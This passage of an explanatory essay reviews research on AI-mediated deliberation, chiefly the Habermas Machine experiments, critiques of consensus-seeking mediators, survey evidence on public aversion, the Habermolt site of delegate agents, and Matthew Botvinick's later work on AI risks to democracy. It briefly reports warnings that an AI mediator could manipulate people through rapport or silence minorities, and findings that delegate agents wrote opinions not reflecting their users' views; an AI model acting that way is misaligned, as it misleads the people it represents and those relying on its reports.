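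The human mediators were participants with no training in mediation, so the result doesn't show how the machine would compare with a professional. According to the LessWrong explainer, these mediators also raised agreement within their groups about as much as the machine did. The machine's clearest advantage was speed, since it wrote in seconds what took people several minutes. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that this saves time for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read and write.

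The researchers also removed parts of the system and compared the results, and found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed. That fits the 2022 finding that selection helped. But the election combines predictions about individuals with a rule for counting them, and the 2022 experiment found no gain from changing the rule. The predictions may therefore matter more than the Schulze method.

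Those predictions depended on data about people. The reward model had only 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and used technology from 2022. It still predicted participants' rankings significantly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger Google model that the researchers had only given instructions. Data on human behaviour had also helped in Koster and colleagues' investment game. However, Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old, and a current model might close the gap without special training.

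### Did people move closer together?

The researchers asked participants for their position on each question before and after the session. Agreement within groups rose by eight percentage points on average. This is about the effect of four people changing sides in an evenly split group of 100, which creates an eight-point gap of 54 to 46.

People who saw one another's opinions without mediation did not converge in this way, which suggests that learning what others thought was not enough to soften people's views. The critiques also helped. Revised statements won more approval than first ones, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort participants had put in by then. In surveys afterwards, participants said they had influenced the outcome most of the time and had almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

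According to The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), when a political scientist asked about polarised topics such as Brexit, Tessler replied that there had been little shift on deeply entrenched issues.

To check whether division fell simply because minorities gave in, the researchers measured how much the majority's and minority's opinions contributed to each group statement. They did this by converting the opinions and statements into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings. In the first statements, each side's influence was proportional to its size, so one dissenter among five would have about a fifth of the influence. After the critiques, the minority had more influence than its share of the group. One plausible reason is that dissenters had more to object to in the first statement.

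Minorities gained influence over the wording, but support tended to rise more for majority positions than for minority ones, as Sharoff (2026) notes in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*. Groups did not always shift towards the majority, however. Christopher Summerfield, one of the senior researchers, told reporters that the machine seemed to respect the majority while trying to write something that "doesn't make the minority feel deeply disenfranchised".

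Dissenters may have changed their minds because they finally saw the majority's case put fairly, or because a conciliatory text made it easier to go along with a position they had no new reason to accept. The researchers found no link between bias in the statements and changes in participants' views. That is evidence against the idea that slanted wording swayed people, but it doesn't show that they changed their minds for good reasons.

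Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, and people over 65 were under-represented among those whose responses trained the system. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK's demographics and recruited with the Sortition Foundation, which promotes the selection of citizens by lot. The questions ranged from Brexit to universal childcare, and the main results held. This makes it less likely that the findings apply only to people who answer surveys online, though all the participants lived in the UK.

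### Agreement and good decisions

These experiments, with groups of up to five people, measured how much participants endorsed a statement and how far their views converged. They did not test whether the groups reached good decisions. The statements were not binding, so participants gave up nothing by agreeing, and the researchers did not track the outcome of any policy. People also dispute whether agreement is the right goal and whether the method would work for thousands of people.

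The designers deliberately chose not to have the Habermas Machine judge the quality of arguments. Tessler and colleagues write that the original system put fair aggregation of opinions ahead of evaluating their substance. Citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts before they deliberate, but the Habermas Machine does not give participants expert information. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as a tool for participants who are already informed. The researchers also did not train the 2022 system for factual accuracy, and warned that its statements could contain falsehoods.

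People can also endorse a statement because it is well written. Bakker and colleagues said they did not know exactly why people preferred their system's statements, which also received more top marks for quality. Five people who shared a mistaken belief about what a policy costs could all endorse a well-written statement based on that belief, and this would count as a success in the experiment.

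## What AI-mediated deliberation leaves in dispute, and where Botvinick went next

The Habermas Machine worked with small groups whose conclusions were not binding. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues, including Botvinick, ask whether AI mediation could also improve democracy on a large scale. They open with the example of how the United States allocates donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, people complained that the system treated some patients unfairly, including the elderly. After public consultation, officials adopted an algorithm that weighs ten factors, and doctors and patient groups praised the change. But the process took 20 years. Tessler and colleagues hope that AI could make such consultation much faster.

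### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that three democratic goals are hard to achieve together: participation by as many people as possible, an equal say for everyone, and careful deliberation. A referendum offers participation and equality, but people can vote without discussing anything. An online forum lets many people debate, but organised interests may dominate it. In Fishkin's deliberative polls, a representative sample receives balanced information and takes part in a structured discussion, but the polls are difficult to extend to a whole population.

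The most obvious way AI could help is by letting more people take part, since no human mediator could combine a thousand written opinions. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, but Tessler and colleagues note that the largest limits grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. They worry more that a statement written to please a thousand people might have little substance, and that nobody could easily check whether the model had invented some of the opinions behind it.

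They suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect all 111 statements and see how the final one came about. Nobody has shown that this works in a real public decision. A view held by one resident in ten could be in the minority at every table and disappear before the second round.

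Treating participants equally depends on every part of the system. Anyone can inspect the rule for counting rankings, but a reward model predicts the rankings themselves. If the model mispredicts the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, the simulated election in effect miscounts their votes. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions and letting them make corrections. Equal treatment also depends on the choice of candidate statements. The original system prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to ensure variety, so a minority might not like any of the statements.

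An AI system could improve the deliberation itself by briefing participants before they meet, helping them express their views, or finding sources when someone disputes a fact. Tessler and colleagues also warn that an assistant could manipulate people by building rapport with them, or unfairly silence a minority by correcting participants' claims.

They also concede that participants who never meet have little chance to develop the trust or empathy they may need to carry out an agreement, and that people who use the system repeatedly might learn to manipulate it. It is also unknown whether people would take part in good faith if a real policy depended on the result. The paper leaves open who should train and run such a system, but is clear that the machine should make proposals that people can amend or reject, and should not produce binding policies on its own.

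### Is agreement the right goal?

In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can help people deliberate but sees problems with a machine that generates consensus. As Zaghouani (2026) summarises the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe reads Habermas as treating some consensus as a precondition for the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation, not as saying that deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Searching for the text that people are most likely to endorse may therefore conflict with Habermas's theory, even though the machine is named after him. It may also conflict with people's autonomy if they cannot contest how the system represents them.

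Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments could criticise the group statement, which partly answers the point about autonomy, but they could not see or correct the machine's predictions of their preferences. Palomo Hernández adds that they did everything alone and in private, so they never had to answer one another. They did not choose the topics either. A language model generated candidate questions from a few examples, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke extremist or offensive replies. That precaution is reasonable in an experiment, but a democracy also has to deal with questions that make people angry.

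Tessler and colleagues reply that "common ground" need not mean full agreement. They take the term from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of conversation, whether or not they believe it. A useful group statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, giving the next discussion an agenda. People might also accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, even if they dislike the outcome itself.

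This is a good answer for a future system, but a weaker defence of the one they tested. That system chose statements by their predicted rankings, so it could choose a frank account of a disagreement only if participants preferred it to a conciliatory text.

Zaghouani proposes changing what the system selects for. In simplified form, each candidate statement would get the score

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

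Coverage measures how well the statement reflects the main groups of opinion, diversity gives extra weight to minority views, and erasure is a penalty for leaving out important criticisms. If β, γ and δ are all 0, only endorsement counts. Participants' representatives and the facilitators would agree on acceptable ranges for the weights before the discussion.

Each statement would also have to name an unresolved conflict. The system would remove a contribution and regenerate the text to find out whose opinion had influenced a clause. Participants could challenge clauses that misrepresented them, and people would have the final vote and a veto. The proposal is a blueprint, so it is not yet evidence that such a system would work. It does show that designers can build a mediator around a goal other than agreement, though someone still has to choose the weights.

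### Organised groups and power

Another objection is that this research treats politics as a conversation between individuals. Most people take part in politics through parties, unions, churches and movements, which defend interests and compete for power. These groups expect to meet again, so they have a reason to compromise and accept defeat. Five strangers who spend 15 minutes writing to an AI have no such relationship. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) make a related criticism in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*. In Zaghouani's summary, they argue that treating technology as the solution takes the politics out of public decisions and bypasses the organisations that connect citizens to government.

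ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition whose members include churches, Islamic centres and childcare providers, shows what lasting relationships can achieve. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while many of its Muslim members supported the decision. The coalition held together because its leaders had spent years negotiating with one another, work that a carefully worded statement about abortion could hardly have replaced. In 2023 it helped to win a large package of social legislation, although its allies had only a one-vote majority in the state senate.

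The kidney consultation can be read in the same way. Patients, donor families, doctors and scientists had conflicting interests and kept having to deal with one another until they reached a compromise most of them could accept. A faster process would have helped patients who were waiting for a transplant. But the compromise may have lasted partly because the groups spent some of the time that Tessler and colleagues would like to save.

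The uses they propose partly answer this objection. They suggest that AI mediators could help a party's factions write a platform, or help rival parties negotiate the wording of a law. These are organised groups with interests to defend, and they could still refuse. The machine would be a drafting tool within ordinary politics. It is not known whether it would help, because the experiments involved individuals with nothing to bargain over.

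The power of technology companies is harder to address through design. Palomo Hernández asks why Google would care about deliberative democracy, and suggests that publishing such research also works as marketing. If people see AI as a neutral peacemaker, they may demand less regulation of it. This concern is a reason to have someone other than an AI company run a mediator that a government relies on, but it doesn't show what the researchers' own motives were or make their findings wrong.

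### Would people take part?

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had already agreed to join a study. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed a broader group of 1,850 people in Germany, chosen to match the population by age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in running a deliberation, drawn at random from a list of 12. Three of the six, also chosen at random, were described as done by AI and the other three as done by humans. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the likely quality of the process.

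Respondents were less interested when AI did the task, by 0.30 points on a scale where the average answer was 3.95. They also rated the quality 0.29 points lower. The gaps are modest, about 0.15 and 0.22 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers varied). Because assignment was random, the mention of AI probably caused these gaps.

The researchers also compared the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. Respondents tended to dislike the use of AI for summarising content, organising arguments and combining opinions, which is close to what the Habermas Machine does. Respondents had no such objection to AI fact-checking, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch considered AI less suited to that task.

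Sharoff points out that the study did not test actual AI outputs. People who dislike the idea of an AI mediator might change their minds after using one. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people often distrust algorithms, even accurate ones, but they think clear explanations and evidence of good results could help. They also cite work by Gelauff and colleagues (2023), in which people rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one.

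Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reply that most people will have no experience of AI mediation when they decide whether to join. The hypothetical question therefore resembles the real decision, though expressing interest is easier than turning up. People may like the machine's statements once they take part, while others stay away because of the machine, so both sets of results can be true.

Who is averse to AI-run deliberation matters more than the average level of aversion. Aversion was strongest among respondents worried about AI, while those who saw large benefits and few risks showed little or none. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide". It would be especially harmful in an assembly on how to regulate AI, because the people most worried about it would be the least likely to attend. Organisers could offer a human mediator as an alternative, but they would lose some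 of the savings that made AI attractive.

### Sending an AI representative

Even willing participants have limited time. *Habermolt*, a paper co-written by Michiel Bakker, one of the Habermas Machine's designers, argues that human attention still limits deliberation. It presents a public website where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. It can then join debates without asking the user, write an opinion, propose group statements and rank other agents' statements. The site uses the Schulze method to pick a winning statement from the rankings. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and the site then recounts the rankings.

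By the time of the May 2026 paper, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates. The agents' opinions were very similar. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same four words. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average embedding similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic, though the second average comes from only 33 opinions. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive, which suggests that the language model may have been filling in text that did not reflect users' views.

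Users were supposed to catch such mistakes, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but checking an agent also takes some of the attention it is meant to save.

*Habermolt* also offers some evidence on whether broad agreement produces bland statements. The researchers compared ten ways of writing a group statement across ten debates, using two AI models as judges. The site's usual method produced the statements that best represented the agents' views, but these had little practical detail. Asking a language model to "be specific" produced statements that were more useful to policymakers, but the judges disagreed sharply about whether they still represented the group. One judge preferred them to a plain AI summary 26% of the time and the other 87%, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

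A more basic problem with delegation is that people may never encounter the other side's reasons if agents deliberate for them. People are supposed to learn from deliberation and sometimes change their minds, and agreement within groups did rise when people used the Habermas Machine themselves. Delegated deliberation is closer to a detailed opinion poll, which would be unreliable if the agents misrepresented their users.

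### From improving democracy to protecting it

In January 2025, Botvinick was still presenting AI as a possible remedy for democracy's troubles, in a Harvard talk called *Can AI Save Democracy?* The abstract describes widespread distrust of democratic institutions and a trend towards illiberal politics, for which digital technology has received some of the blame. Botvinick proposed to consider whether AI might "instead help us reinvigorate democracy", and gave the research on finding common ground as an example.

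He was then senior director of research and a senior adviser on technology and policy at Google DeepMind, according to iCivics' *Matthew Botvinick*. He later became a fellow at Yale Law School. In March 2026 Anthropic announced that he was joining to lead work on AI and the rule of law at its new Anthropic Institute, which studies how powerful AI will affect society.

His book *AI and Political Freedom: The Risk to Democracy and How to Respond* came out in October 2026. According to the description from its publisher, Princeton University Press, Botvinick argues that AI is likely to damage democratic institutions where they are weakest and become a useful tool for would-be authoritarian leaders. Mass unemployment caused by AI could make people more receptive to authoritarian appeals. Security crises could give governments an opportunity to abuse emergency powers. Using AI in intelligence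 work could lead to surveillance for political ends.

Better alignment would not necessarily prevent any of this. An AI system that identified a government's critics could be doing what its operators intended, and one that replaced millions of workers could be serving its customers well. According to the publisher's description, Botvinick wants to reinforce democratic institutions and eventually to reimagine how democracy works, with "richer and more engaging forms of citizen participation". The description does not specify whether these would include AI mediators.

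That interest in participation connects the book to his earlier work. In 2022, he and his colleagues let people vote on how to divide money, and they then built systems to help people write shared statements. But the 2022 essay was about how AI could benefit people most, whereas the book, as its publisher describes it, is about how democratic institutions can withstand AI. Much of that work belongs to lawyers, legislators and political scientists rather than to the cognitive scientists the essay called on.

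The change is partly one of emphasis. Botvinick is also the last-named author of *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy*, in which Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues write that AI poses substantial challenges for democracy but could also help people find common ground and educate citizens. A better mediator could not, in any case, solve mass unemployment or politicised surveillance.

Botvinick has worked for AI developers throughout this period, first at DeepMind and then at Anthropic. The publisher calls him a "leading tech insider", and his position gives him knowledge that few constitutional lawyers have. But the industry whose effects on democracy he is assessing also pays his salary, and the book's description mentions the growing political power of technology companies as one of its worries.
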